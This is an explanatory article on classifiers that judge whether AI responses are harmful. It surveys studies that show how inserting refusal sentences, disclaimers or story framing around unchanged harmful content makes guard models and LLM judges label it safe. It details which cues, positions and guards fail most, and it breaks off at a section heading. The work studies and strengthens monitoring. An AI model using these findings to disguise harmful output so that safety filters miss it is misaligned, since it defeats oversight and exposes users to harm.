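# How refusals, disclaimers and fictional framing mislead classifiers that judge AI responses

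## How classifiers judge whether a response is harmful

A response-harm classifier is an automatic system that labels an AI model's response harmful or unharmful. Chatbots produce far more text than people could check by hand, so companies place these classifiers between the chatbot and the user, and researchers use them to grade safety tests. Some, known as guard models, are language models trained for the job. Others, known as LLM (large language model) judges, are general chat models given a grading prompt. Both kinds can correctly label a response harmful, then label the same content unharmful when it opens with a refusal, carries a warning or is told as a story. A frame is text or style of this kind that surrounds the substance of a response.

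The classifier usually receives the user's request together with the response, and often a written policy that defines harm. Some responses are impossible to judge without the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a guard model from the company Astroware AI, gives the example of a reply that begins "Sure, here is the recipe". Whether that is harmful depends on what the user wanted to make. The classifier returns at least a label, and often more. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, returns a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe), a category of harm, and whether the response was a refusal, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

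In a harmless example from Rao, Han and colleagues' *WildGuard* (2024), a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program, and the chatbot explains how. WildGuard, the guard model they built at the Allen Institute for AI, receives a short instruction, the request and the response. It then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Here the correct answer to all three is no. If the chatbot instead misread the word "kill" and declined to assist with violence, the correct answer on refusal would be yes. The other two would still be no, since the request is harmless and the refusal, though unhelpful, is not harmful.

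### Five kinds of classifier

The crudest method is keyword matching, which searches a response for stock phrases of apology or inability. Rao and colleagues compiled their list by reading refusals, and it also contains phrases like "September 2021", presumably because older chatbots mentioned the date when their training data ended. A helpful answer can contain that date too. The method also only detects refusals, so anyone who uses it to measure harm has to assume that every other response is harmful.

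A fine-tuned guard model is a general language model that its developer has trained further on labelled requests and responses until it outputs the labels itself. WildGuard, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter model that Rao and colleagues trained on 86,759 examples in about five hours. Other examples include Meta's Llama Guard series and Qwen3Guard. Training largely determines what such a model treats as harm, even when its prompt repeats a list of categories. Most of these guards need the finished response, but a few, including HaloGuard 2.0 and one version of Qwen3Guard, score it token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot writes.

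Some guard models, including GuardReasoner and OmniGuard, write an analysis before they give a label, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B has both a fast mode and a reasoning mode, as *Opir* (2026) describes. The ShieldLM prompt reprinted in *SafePyramid* (2026) requires the label first and the analysis afterwards, so the analysis can justify the label but can't change it.

ShieldLM is also an example of a guard model that takes its policy as text, which lets whoever deploys it rewrite the definition of harm without retraining anything. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the best-known model of this type, and it reasons as well, so the kinds overlap. For a comparison of guard models, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gave gpt-oss-safeguard a one-page policy with a list of violations, an exemption and worked examples. The exemption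 covers sensitive topics that a user raises for education, news or fiction without seeking to enable harm. That is a sensible rule, and it also means that an educational or fictional frame is something the classifier has to weigh. It cannot simply ignore it. (This policy applied to users' messages, but a policy for responses needs some version of the same exemption.)

An LLM judge is a general chat model given grading instructions but no special training. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4, asking it whether the request deserved an answer, whether the response answered or refused, and, if the response did not refuse, whether it was harmful. They tried several other prompts, including ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but this one, with one-word answers, did best overall. If the judge mistakes a harmful response for a refusal, the question about harm no longer applies.

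### Why harm and refusal are separate questions

Whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal are separate questions. Rao and colleagues tested whether harm labels could stand in for refusal labels. They took guards that only label harm, counted every harmful response as compliance and every safe one as a refusal, and compared the results with human labels. This worked fairly well for harmful requests, where MD-Judge, the strongest of these guards at detecting harm, scored 85.7 out of 100 on the F1 measure defined below. Its score fell to 55.5 over all requests, including harmless ones, because a helpful answer to a harmless question is safe without being a refusal.

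The shortcut also fails in the other direction, which matters more for framing. A response can contain the words of a refusal and still do what the user asked. Rao and colleagues instructed their human annotators not to count a response as a refusal if it declines and then answers anyway, answers with warnings or disclaimers, or hides the answer in a story. In a worked example, a chatbot puts hateful emails inside a story about a stranded alien, and the annotators learn to label the response harmful and not a refusal.

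Under the rules, a response can be both a refusal and harmful. A reply that carries out some of the requested tasks and declines others counts as a refusal, but the part it completes may still be harmful.

WildGuard's separate outputs can represent that combination, although its training data contain no example of it among responses to harmful requests. It scored an F1 of 88.6 for recognising refusals on its own test set, compared with 92.4 for GPT-4 and 66.3 for keyword matching.

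### What a miss costs

In a live product, the classifier filters responses by blocking or replacing those it labels harmful, so any harmful response it misses reaches the person who asked for it. Rao and colleagues simulated this with Tulu-2, an open chat model, and 2,000 harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards. Without a filter, the model complied with 79.8% of them. With the WildGuard classifier screening both requests and responses, the figure fell to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%. This result doesn't separate the effect of screening responses from that of screening requests.

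False alarms also do harm, and Artificial Analysis advises product builders to lean towards the less harmful error, so those building a children's service should accept some needless blocking, while those building a creative writing tool may prefer to let a few bad cases through. A filter that waits for the finished response delays the user, while one that scores each token has to judge fragments that could still turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a set of instructions.

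Classifiers are also used to score chatbots. Researchers send a chatbot a fixed set of harmful requests, run a classifier over the responses, and report the share labelled harmful. Missing a harmful response here doesn't directly hurt anyone, but it makes the chatbot look safer than it is and distorts every comparison that uses the score. The Tulu-2 experiment combined the two uses. GPT-4 decided which responses counted as compliance, so the 79.8% and 2.4% figures both depend on an LLM judge's labels.

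### Counting the errors

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guard models on WildGuardTest, the human-labelled test set released with WildGuard. Dropping items with missing labels left 282 harmful and 1,406 unharmful responses. The counts for WildGuard below are calculated from the paper's reported scores.

| Human label | WildGuard: harmful | WildGuard: unharmful | Total |
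|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 190 | 92 | 282 |
| Unharmful | 29 | 1,377 | 1,406 |
| Total | 219 | 1,469 | 1,688 |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags as harmful, here 190 of 282 (67.4%). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful responses it misses, 92 of 282 (32.6%). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful, 190 of 219 (86.8%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unharmful responses that it flags, 29 of 1,406 (2.1%).

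F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 75.9% for WildGuard. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier needs both to be high for a good F1. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because WildGuard labels 92.8% of these responses correctly, but a program that called everything unharmful would still be right 83.3% of the time. The table also shows that WildGuard, used as a scorer, underestimates the share of harmful responses at 13.0%, when the true share is 16.7%.

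A weakness of F1 is that it depends on the proportion of harmful responses in the test set. If half the responses had been harmful and WildGuard had kept the same recall and FPR, its F1 would have been about 79.5%. None of these measures shows whether a classifier changes its verdict when a response is edited. Researchers measure this with the flip rate and compare it with a noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes on identical input.

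Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, argue that recall should come first, because missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. That is reasonable for many products, but recall alone would reward a classifier that flagged everything. Recall also depends on which labels count as unsafe. In their tests of Qwen3Guard, counting the "controversial" label as safe instead of unsafe lowered recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and raised precision from 68.8% to 89.1%. They tested only prompts, but anyone using the model on responses must also decide how to count that label.

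### Scores on ordinary tests in 2026

The baselines that evaluators choose give a rough idea of which open guard models people use. *UniGuard* (2026) describes Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as widely used. WildGuard, now two years old, still appears in most comparisons, alongside NVIDIA's Nemotron guards, Google's ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard. Lenin and colleagues collected F1 scores for many of these models on six English sets of unedited responses. Three of the sets appear below: HarmBench (responses to harmful requests), SafeRLHF (question-and-answer pairs with human safety labels) and WildGuardTest.

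| Guard model | Parameters | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 83.3 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 62.9 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| OmniGuard (reasons first) | 7B | 79.9 | 64.2 | 72.1 | 78.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (takes a policy) | 20B | 88.2 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
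| Shieldstral (takes a policy) | 3B | 87.0 | 62.0 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8B | 96.4 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 83.6 |

Model size predicts very little, since the largest model in the table has the lowest average and the smallest ties for the highest. HaloGuard's top average should be discounted because its makers, Lenin and colleagues, chose its decision thresholds on these same six sets and built its second round of training data partly from an earlier version's errors on them. They did screen out copies and near-copies of the test items, and HaloGuard still scored 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other. Even so, the tests influenced its design more than they would have influenced a guard first tested on them after it was finished. The figures for the other models come from the Qwen and Shieldstral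 reports, whose writers were also presenting their own models.

Independent runs that overlap with the table give similar scores. On WildGuardTest, Feng and colleagues got 79.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and 75.9 for WildGuard, both within a point of the table's figures.

The averages hide how many harmful responses these models miss. Feng and colleagues ran nine guards on the unaltered responses in WildGuardTest, and the share of harmful responses missed (the FNR) ranged from 19% for the larger Qwen3Guard to 38% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a recall of only 53.6% and an accuracy of 76.0% for the same Llama Guard model over five test sets.

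Some of those misses are arguable, because the human labels are also unreliable. Three annotators labelled each WildGuardTest item for three tasks, and they agreed least on response harm, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, compared with 0.72 for refusals (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard had made on the benchmarks. They judged 19.4% to be wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to be disagreements over policy, with some errors falling under both. A guard's maker has an interest in blaming the labels, but the low kappa is also evidence that they are unreliable. Gaps of two or three points between the leading guards are therefore too small to mean much. Llama Guard trails them by over ten points, though part of that gap may also come from different definitions of harm.

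## When a frame should not change the verdict, and how flips are counted

A changed verdict is a mistake only if the frame left the harm unchanged. Suppose someone turns a set of burglary instructions into a short story and the instructions drop out. A classifier that labels the original harmful and the story unharmful gets both right. Anyone who counts flips as errors therefore has to show that the edits preserved the content.

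Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, did this by adding fixed text before or after 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and recorded attacks. A byte-level check confirmed that all 2,700 edited copies contained the original response intact. Feng and colleagues also kept every original word, inserting refusal cues only at sentence boundaries.

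This removes the risk that a rewrite loses some harmful detail. New words can still change the meaning of the whole message, though, and whether that matters depends on the policy's definition of harm.

### What published policies allow

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen hazard categories for Llama Guard 4. The categories for violent, non-violent and sex crimes all cover content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" the crime. None of the fourteen mentions fiction, education or warnings. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) write in *Llama Guard* that the first version should judge only by the categories in its prompt and their descriptions. To train it to do this, they deleted the violated category from the prompt in some examples and changed the label to safe. On this reading, a frame should matter only when it changes whether the response fits a description.

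A story enables burglary if it explains how to break into a house in enough detail for a reader to copy, even if the explanation is a character teaching an apprentice. Merely mentioning that a character got into a house doesn't enable burglary. A story that makes the burglar a hero but gives no usable detail is harder to judge, because it might "excuse" the crime, and Meta gives no guidance on this case. For sexual content and child sexual abuse, Meta bars the depiction itself, so a story that contains it violates the policy whether or not anyone could learn from it.

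OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the open-source safety group ROOST, is more explicit about fiction. It includes an example policy on dangerous activities for teenagers, which treats "narrative walkthroughs" as violations if they effectively model how to do the activity. The same policy allows news reports without replicable detail, critical or educational discussion, and refusals. It also forbids glorifying a dangerous activity, even with no instructions at all. So tone can rightly change the verdict here, because an admiring frame could turn an acceptable account of a stunt into a violation. (This is a sample for developers to adapt.)

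Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for the first Llama Guard has the oldest and clearest wording on education. For each category, it lists what a chatbot should not do and what it can do. The chatbot can help people understand how crimes are committed, as long as the explanation isn't detailed enough to serve as a roadmap. It can explain how drugs are manufactured, but not step by step. Meta and OpenAI both limit how much detail a response can give, and neither allows more because of a stated educational purpose. The educational exemption in Artificial Analysis' policy is looser, but it applies to what users send. A statement of purpose in the response was written by the chatbot, which usually can't know whether the user is on a course. A company whose users are authorised, such as a security firm, can say so in the policy.

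Adding a warning can sometimes properly change the verdict. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, counts financial, medical, legal or electoral advice as a violation if it is "unqualified", meaning without a disclaimer. Under that rule, adding a disclaimer to a page of medical advice can turn a violation into an acceptable response, unless the page also presents something dangerous as categorically safe. Meta's category for Llama Guard 4 covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice and makes no exception for disclaimers, even though the model's categories come from the MLCommons taxonomy, according to NVIDIA's page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. If adding a disclaimer changes a classifier's verdict, the change could therefore be an error under Meta's wording but correct under the MLCommons wording.

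That exception covers advice but not dangerous instructions. OpenAI's example policy labels a response with "safety-first" steps for piercing an ear at home as a violation. If a user expressed an intention to harm themselves, Inan and colleagues treated any reply without links to health resources as inappropriate, however supportive, so adding a sentence with those links can properly change the verdict.

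A refusal followed by full compliance is much easier to judge. None of these policies excuses harmful content because the chatbot declined first, and someone who wanted the instructions still has them. WildGuard's annotators likewise did not count such responses as refusals. There may be a narrow exception where the harm lies entirely in an endorsement, because a sentence of disapproval before a response that praises an attack weakens the praise, whereas it doesn't make working instructions any less usable.

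### Additions that change the tone and additions that make a claim

Zhou and colleagues divided their nine frames by whether they add a claim that someone could dispute. Five are tone-only: a disclaimer, ethical reflection, an imitation of a model's private reasoning, a moralising ending, and a lecture at the end of a refusal. The other four add a claim. Two of these appear in harmful responses (a refusal and a statement that the material is for a university course), and two appear in refusals (an opening that announces the requested information and an opening that names dangerous topics).

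The split exists because a critic can reasonably argue that a refusal changes what the message asserts, even though every word of the original remains. That argument is harder to make for an ethical preamble. Flips on tone-only additions are therefore more reliable evidence of classifier error, but they are also much rarer. On the two classifiers most sensitive to framing, claim-adding frames flipped roughly three times as many verdicts as tone-only ones.

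The groups are not cleanly separated. Zhou and colleagues classed the disclaimer as tone-only, but it also presents the material as educational, which is a claim about its purpose. The refusal frame also calls the text that follows hypothetical, so it makes two changes at once. Neither problem changes how harmful the underlying text is, but both make it harder to know which words caused a flip.

The dispute over claims is easy to settle for most of the eight classifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested. Five LLM judges (two of them GPT-4o-mini with different grading prompts) and gpt-oss-safeguard were told to judge whether the response contains usable harmful detail and to disregard tone. Five of these six were also told explicitly that a response is unsafe if it refuses and then supplies the detail. A flip by any of the six is therefore an error under the classifier's own instructions. Llama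 Guard 4 received only its standard categories, so the argument that its flips are errors rests on the absence of any exemption in those categories. The MLCommons objection about advice affects few items, since "expert advice" accounts for 23 of the 277 harmful responses that Llama Guard 4 labelled correctly before the edits.

### Checking the assumption with people

To test whether the flips were mistakes, Zhou and colleagues had people label 100 flips and 45 controls. The annotators judged the content unchanged in all 145 items. In 90 of the 100 flips, they agreed that the classifier's new verdict was wrong. The other 10 were responses that the benchmark listed as refusals but in which the annotators found usable harmful content, often behind role-play that only sounded like a refusal. In those cases, the benchmark label was wrong and the classifier's new verdict was right.

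The 90% figure combines two different results. Of the 100 flips, 44 were harmful responses that a frame made look safe, and 56 were refusals that a frame made look dangerous. All ten failures were among the refusals, so the annotators confirmed all 44 flips on harmful responses, which matter most for safety. The refusal flips provide little evidence about modern classifiers, because 51 of the 56 came from the keyword baseline, which changed its verdict only on refusals.

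The check was limited because one annotator, who labelled all 145 items, was an author of the paper, and the other, a graduate student from the same lab, labelled only 40. The student didn't know the hypothesis or which items were flips. On those 40 items, the two disagreed about harm only once, over the frame that names dangerous topics (a kappa of 0.949). They never disagreed about whether the content was unchanged. The reported kappa of 1.0 for that question means only this, because kappa is undefined when every label is the same. Agreement there was almost guaranteed, since the original text was still present byte for byte. The agreement about harm is stronger evidence, and an outside team could usefully repeat the harm labelling on all 145 items.

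Wrong labels do less damage when counting flips than when measuring accuracy. If the content is the same and the verdict is different, the classifier got one of the two wrong, whatever the true label is. The label is needed only to tell which one. This helps on WildGuardTest, where annotators often disagreed about response harm, but not with rewritten responses, because the text has changed and people have to judge the new version.

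### Two rates with different denominators

Zhou and colleagues measure the flip rate for one frame at a time:

flip rate = verdicts correct on the original and wrong after the edit / verdicts correct on the original

For harmful responses, the flip rate is the probability that the classifier labels the edited version unharmful, given that it labelled the original harmful. In the largest reported case among LLM judges and guard models, adding a refusal flipped the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 58 of the 291 harmful responses it had judged correctly, or 19.9%.

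Feng and colleagues use the detection failure rate, DFR@3, which covers three refusal cues together:

DFR@3 = (1 / N) × Σ max(I₁, I₂, I₃)

Here N is the number of harmful responses in the test set, including those the classifier missed from the start. For each response, I₁ is 1 if the first cue changes the verdict from harmful to unharmful and 0 otherwise, and I₂ and I₃ are defined the same way for the other two cues. The maximum of the three values is 1 if at least one cue changes the verdict. A response the classifier missed from the start always scores 0, so DFR@3 cannot exceed recall.

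To turn DFR@3 into a share of the responses that the classifier originally caught, divide it by recall:

share of caught responses lost = DFR@3 / recall

With the cues at the start of the response, WildGuard had a DFR@3 of 37.72% on WildGuardTest and a recall of 67.38%. Dividing gives 56%, so at least one of the three sentences undid more than half of its correct detections. (The published rate fits 106 responses out of 281, although the test set has 282 harmful responses. Using 106 of the 190 it caught also gives 56%.)

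The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. The second and third rows below come from Aegis2 Test, an NVIDIA test set, with the cues placed at the end of the response.

| Guard model | Test set and position | Recall | DFR@3 | Share of caught responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardTest, start | 67.38% | 37.72% | 56% |
| WildGuard 7B | Aegis2 Test, end | 84.77% | 59.39% | 70% |
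| Llama Guard 3 1B | Aegis2 Test, end | 48.73% | 39.09% | 80% |

On Aegis2 Test, Llama Guard 3 lost a larger share of the harmful responses it had caught than the other classifier did. Its DFR@3 is still much lower because it caught less than half of the harmful responses to begin with.

DFR@3 is still the better number for someone running a filter, because it adds directly to the false negative rate. WildGuard missed 32.62% of harmful responses without any edit and another 37.72% when a cue was added, so about 70% got past it either unedited or with one of three short sentences. The share of caught responses that flip better measures how strongly the classifier relies on the cue.

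Even after the division, DFR@3 can be higher than the flip rate for a single frame, because it gives the classifier three chances to fail. For WildGuard the two are the same, since one cue accounts for the entire 37.72%. For the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, the rate is between 10% and 17% for each cue alone, 21.71% for the three together, and 28.11% with six cues. Feng and colleagues allow for this by running three neutral sentences, such as one about the capital of France, through the same calculation. WildGuard's rate for these was 0.71%, so merely inserting text has almost no effect on its verdicts.

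### Separating flips from noise

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most probable next word. This especially affects flip rates, which count only responses that the classifier first judged correctly, so random variation can only add errors.

Zhou and colleagues therefore scored each unedited response three times. Their noise floor is the share of responses whose three verdicts were not all the same. They count a flip rate as real only if its whole 95% confidence interval, calculated from 5,000 random resamples of the responses, lies above this floor. The floor was 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini but 4.8% for DeepSeek-Chat, higher than any of DeepSeek's flip rates, so they drew no conclusion about how framing affects that model.

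This bar is slightly too strict. If a judge's random errors are independent between runs, three runs disagree 1.5 times as often as two, and a flip compares only two. The floor can also be too low, because a frame may make the judge less stable. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 10.0% of responses once a refusal preceded them. Taking the majority of three verdicts on the edited responses removes most of this instability, and it lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. The floor for Llama Guard 4 is weaker evidence, because its hosting service didn't permit repeated runs on the originals and Zhou and colleagues estimated it from edited responses.

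They also tested whether changes of verdict ran mainly in one direction, using the exact McNemar test. Let b be the number of responses that moved from harmful to unharmful after the edit, and c the number that moved the other way. The test ignores responses whose verdict stayed the same. If the frame had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

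p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here n = b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (If b and c are equal, p is 1.)

When Zhou and colleagues added a disclaimer to harmful responses, ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts moved from unharmful to harmful and none moved back. That gives p = 2 × 1/1,024, or about 0.002. Because they tested nine frames on each classifier, they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, giving 0.018. The flip rate was still 0%, because all ten were harmful responses that Claude had originally missed. The disclaimer had made Claude stricter, so a report of a significant result needs to state the direction of the change.

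The ethical preamble gave a less clear result on GPT-4o-mini, where it flipped 14 correct verdicts and fixed 5 of the 9 wrong ones (McNemar p = 0.064 before any correction). On the same responses, Zhou and colleagues also compared the 14 flips with the number of times the judge disagreed with itself on repeated originals. There were no such disagreements, and the difference is significant even after correction (p = 0.001). The preamble clearly changes the judge's verdicts more than repetition does, but the evidence that it makes the judge more lenient overall is only suggestive.

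## Adding a refusal to an unchanged harmful response

A refusal is an easy frame to test because one added sentence can decline the request while the rest of the response stays the same. Feng and colleagues ran this test on nine guard models from six families. They tested a small model and an 8-billion-parameter model from each of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The other three were WildGuard and two NVIDIA guards, Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 and Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning.

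The three refusal cues came from the most common refusals in WildGuard's training data. The first is a flat statement that the chatbot cannot do what the user asked. The second adds an apology before that statement, and the third is a greeting and an offer of help that ends by declining. Each cue was inserted before the first sentence of a response, before the sentence nearest the middle, or after the last sentence.

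The three neutral control sentences are an announcement of the requested information, a remark that the topic involves safety considerations, and a statement of France's capital. Feng and colleagues report results for these controls only at the start of WildGuardTest responses, which makes the results at other positions harder to interpret.

The 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest came from a range of chat models. Rao and colleagues sent each model a request with an added instruction to comply or to refuse. Another 394 harmful responses came from Aegis2 Test. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) describe generating the original responses with a single model, Mistral-7B, without checking that they were coherent. Human annotators voted on each exchange as a whole. If they found it unsafe, three language models, chosen for their agreement with WildGuard, voted on whether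 the response itself was harmful. The labels therefore lean towards WildGuard's judgement, which may partly explain why its recall is higher on Aegis2 Test than on WildGuardTest.

### Refusals at the start of a response

The table shows the results when the cues came at the start of the response. DFR@3 again covers the three refusal cues together, and the control column gives the same measure for the three control sentences. The last column is DFR@3 divided by recall.

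| Guard model | Recall | DFR@3 | Controls | Share of caught responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% | 56% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% | 28% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% | 10% |
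| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% | 7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% | 8% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% | 8% |

The effect is clearest in WildGuard, whose labels flip more than fifty times as often with refusals as with controls. GuardReasoner writes an analysis before its label and is less sensitive, but refusals still flip its labels about three to four times as often as controls do.

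The NVIDIA guards behave differently. On Llama Nemotron Safety Guard, the sentence announcing the requested information flipped the verdict on 5.06% of harmful responses, nearly as many as the strongest refusal cue (5.57%). Adding a sentence changes a few of this guard's verdicts whatever the content, and refusals have no special effect. NVIDIA trained both guards on Aegis2 or data derived from it, which contain a wider variety of safe replies to harmful requests than WildGuard's data. Feng and colleagues think this explains the difference.

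DFR@3 hides a difference between the refusals and the controls for the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models, because it counts a response once however many cues flip it. By this measure, these models look as steady as the NVIDIA guards. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the refusals flipped 18 of 282 verdicts and the controls flipped 12, a gap too small to conclude much from.

Individually, the three refusals flipped 17, 15 and 10 of the model's verdicts, but these flips involved only 18 different responses. The controls flipped 4, 6 and 4 verdicts, involving 12 different responses. Because the refusals kept flipping verdicts on the same responses, their effect looks like a real reaction to refusals, while the controls' scattered flips look like noise. The flat refusal, a single sentence, flipped 17 verdicts, compared with 4 for the one-sentence fact about France. The effect on this model is probably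 real, but it is small.

For Qwen3Guard 8B, the control figure comes almost entirely from the remark about safety considerations, which flipped 11 verdicts. The fact about France flipped two and the announcement flipped none. The safety remark is arguably a mild frame itself, which makes it a poor control for this model. The refusal with an apology flipped 12 verdicts, only one more than the safety remark.

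Feng and colleagues treated Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful, so they did not count a change from "unsafe" to "controversial" as a flip. The rates in the table may therefore be too low for anyone who treats that label as safe.

LLM judges vary just as widely. Zhou and colleagues found that the same refusal flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

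### The wording of the refusal

To find out which part of a refusal matters, Feng and colleagues cut two of the cues into pieces and tested each piece on WildGuard. Words that referred to the user's request without declining it flipped no verdicts. An expression of inability that broke off before naming what the chatbot could not do flipped the verdict on 4.63% of harmful responses. Adding the verb raised this to 9.96%, and completing the sentence raised it to 21.35%.

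The cue with an apology followed the same pattern. The apology alone flipped 7.12%, the apology with an unfinished refusal flipped 16.01%, and the whole sentence flipped 37.72%. That is more than the sum of the separate effects of the apology and the flat refusal (28.47%).

Feng and colleagues conclude from these results that the guard responds to how fully a sentence expresses a refusal. Words taken from a refusal had no effect until part of the sentence expressed a refusal or an apology, which counts against the guard merely tallying words that often appear in safe responses. Length doesn't explain the results either, because the fact about France is as long as the flat refusal and flipped almost no verdicts.

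Their additional tests suggest that this is only part of the answer. They tried three more refusals on WildGuard, all complete sentences. One, which differs from the apologetic cue only in how it apologises, also flipped 37.72%. Another, which describes the speaker as a helpful assistant before declining, flipped 14.95%. The last, which declines to give information or guidance on the topic, flipped 7.12%, no more than an apology alone. Equally complete refusals can therefore differ fivefold in effect. Familiarity is a plausible reason, because the main cues come from the most common refusals in WildGuard's training data. A fragment is both less complete and less familiar than a whole sentence, so the tests don't separate completeness from familiarity.

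The same sentences affect other guards differently. The refusal that mentions a helpful assistant flipped 8.16% of responses for Qwen3Guard 8B, more than the three main cues together (6.03%). It also flipped more than all three together for the smallest Qwen3Guard (13.83% against 8.87%) and Llama Guard 3 1B (19.50% against 18.09%). Cues drawn from WildGuard's training data are well suited to WildGuard, so the main results probably make the other guards look somewhat steadier than they are.

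Going from three cues to six raised WildGuard's rate only from 37.72% to 38.08%, a single extra response, and the guard still caught about 80 of the harmful responses whichever of the six was added. GuardReasoner 8B's rate rose from 15.96% to 18.44%. Six fixed sentences are a small sample of the ways a chatbot can decline, so for most of these guards the measured rates are best treated as a minimum.

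### Refusals in the middle and at the end

Developers could not solve the problem just by removing an opening refusal before classification, because the guards also react to refusals at other positions. The table reports DFR@3 and omits the NVIDIA guards, which Feng and colleagues found much less sensitive at every position and left out of the detailed comparison.

| Guard model | WildGuardTest: start | Middle | End | Aegis2 Test: start | Middle | End |
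|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 18.86% | 19.57% | 54.82% | 56.35% | 59.39% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 9.25% | 5.34% | 30.10% | 27.30% | 23.72% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 7.80% | 5.67% | 21.23% | 14.83% | 14.32% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 8.51% | 23.76% | 8.12% | 14.72% | 39.09% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 2.84% | 10.64% | 12.18% | 11.68% | 23.86% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.26% | 16.67% | 11.93% | 10.41% | 12.69% |
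| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 2.13% | 3.55% | 4.06% | 2.79% | 4.31% |

Across the seven guards, adding a refusal to the end of harmful responses flipped an average of 12.17% of verdicts on WildGuardTest and 25.34% on Aegis2 Test. Adding it to the start flipped 16.39% and 20.35%, respectively.

An added refusal affects both GuardReasoner models most at the start of the response, less in the middle, and least at the end. It affects both Llama Guard 3 models most at the end, where the 1-billion-parameter version reaches 39.09% on Aegis2 Test.

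The same patterns appeared in a third test set, so they are unlikely to be accidents. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,733 harmful responses from BeaverTails, a collection of question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. The rates for both GuardReasoner models again fell steadily from start to end. The rates for both Llama Guard 3 models again peaked at the end, where the smaller model reached 39.41%. WildGuard was again the most sensitive guard at the start, with 45.24%.

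No result shows how often a neutral sentence at the end of a response changes Llama Guard 3's verdict, so part of the 39.09% could come from adding any text there. That part is unlikely to be large, since no guard exceeded 5.67% with the three control sentences at the start. The same doubt is serious for Qwen3Guard 8B, whose rates on Aegis2 Test are all below 5% and may reflect only instability.

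WildGuard's flip rate is higher on Aegis2 Test partly because it caught more of the harmful responses there, so more correct verdicts could flip. But the share of caught responses that it missed once an opening refusal was added also rose, from 56% to 65%. Nobody checked the Mistral responses for coherence, so some may be muddled enough that a guard only narrowly labels them harmful, and a refusal could then easily flip the verdict. This would raise the flip rates even if the guards were no worse on clearly harmful text.

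Feng and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work on chatbots by Qi and colleagues, who found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A chatbot that begins with a refusal tends to continue refusing. The guards in these tests judge responses rather than write them, and a refusal can change their classification even when it comes after all the harmful content.

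A closing refusal should matter less for a guard that scores each token as the chatbot writes, because the guard would already have judged the harmful text before the refusal appeared. An opening refusal could still affect its scores. Feng and colleagues evaluated guards that read the finished response, so neither possibility has been tested.

### Small and large models

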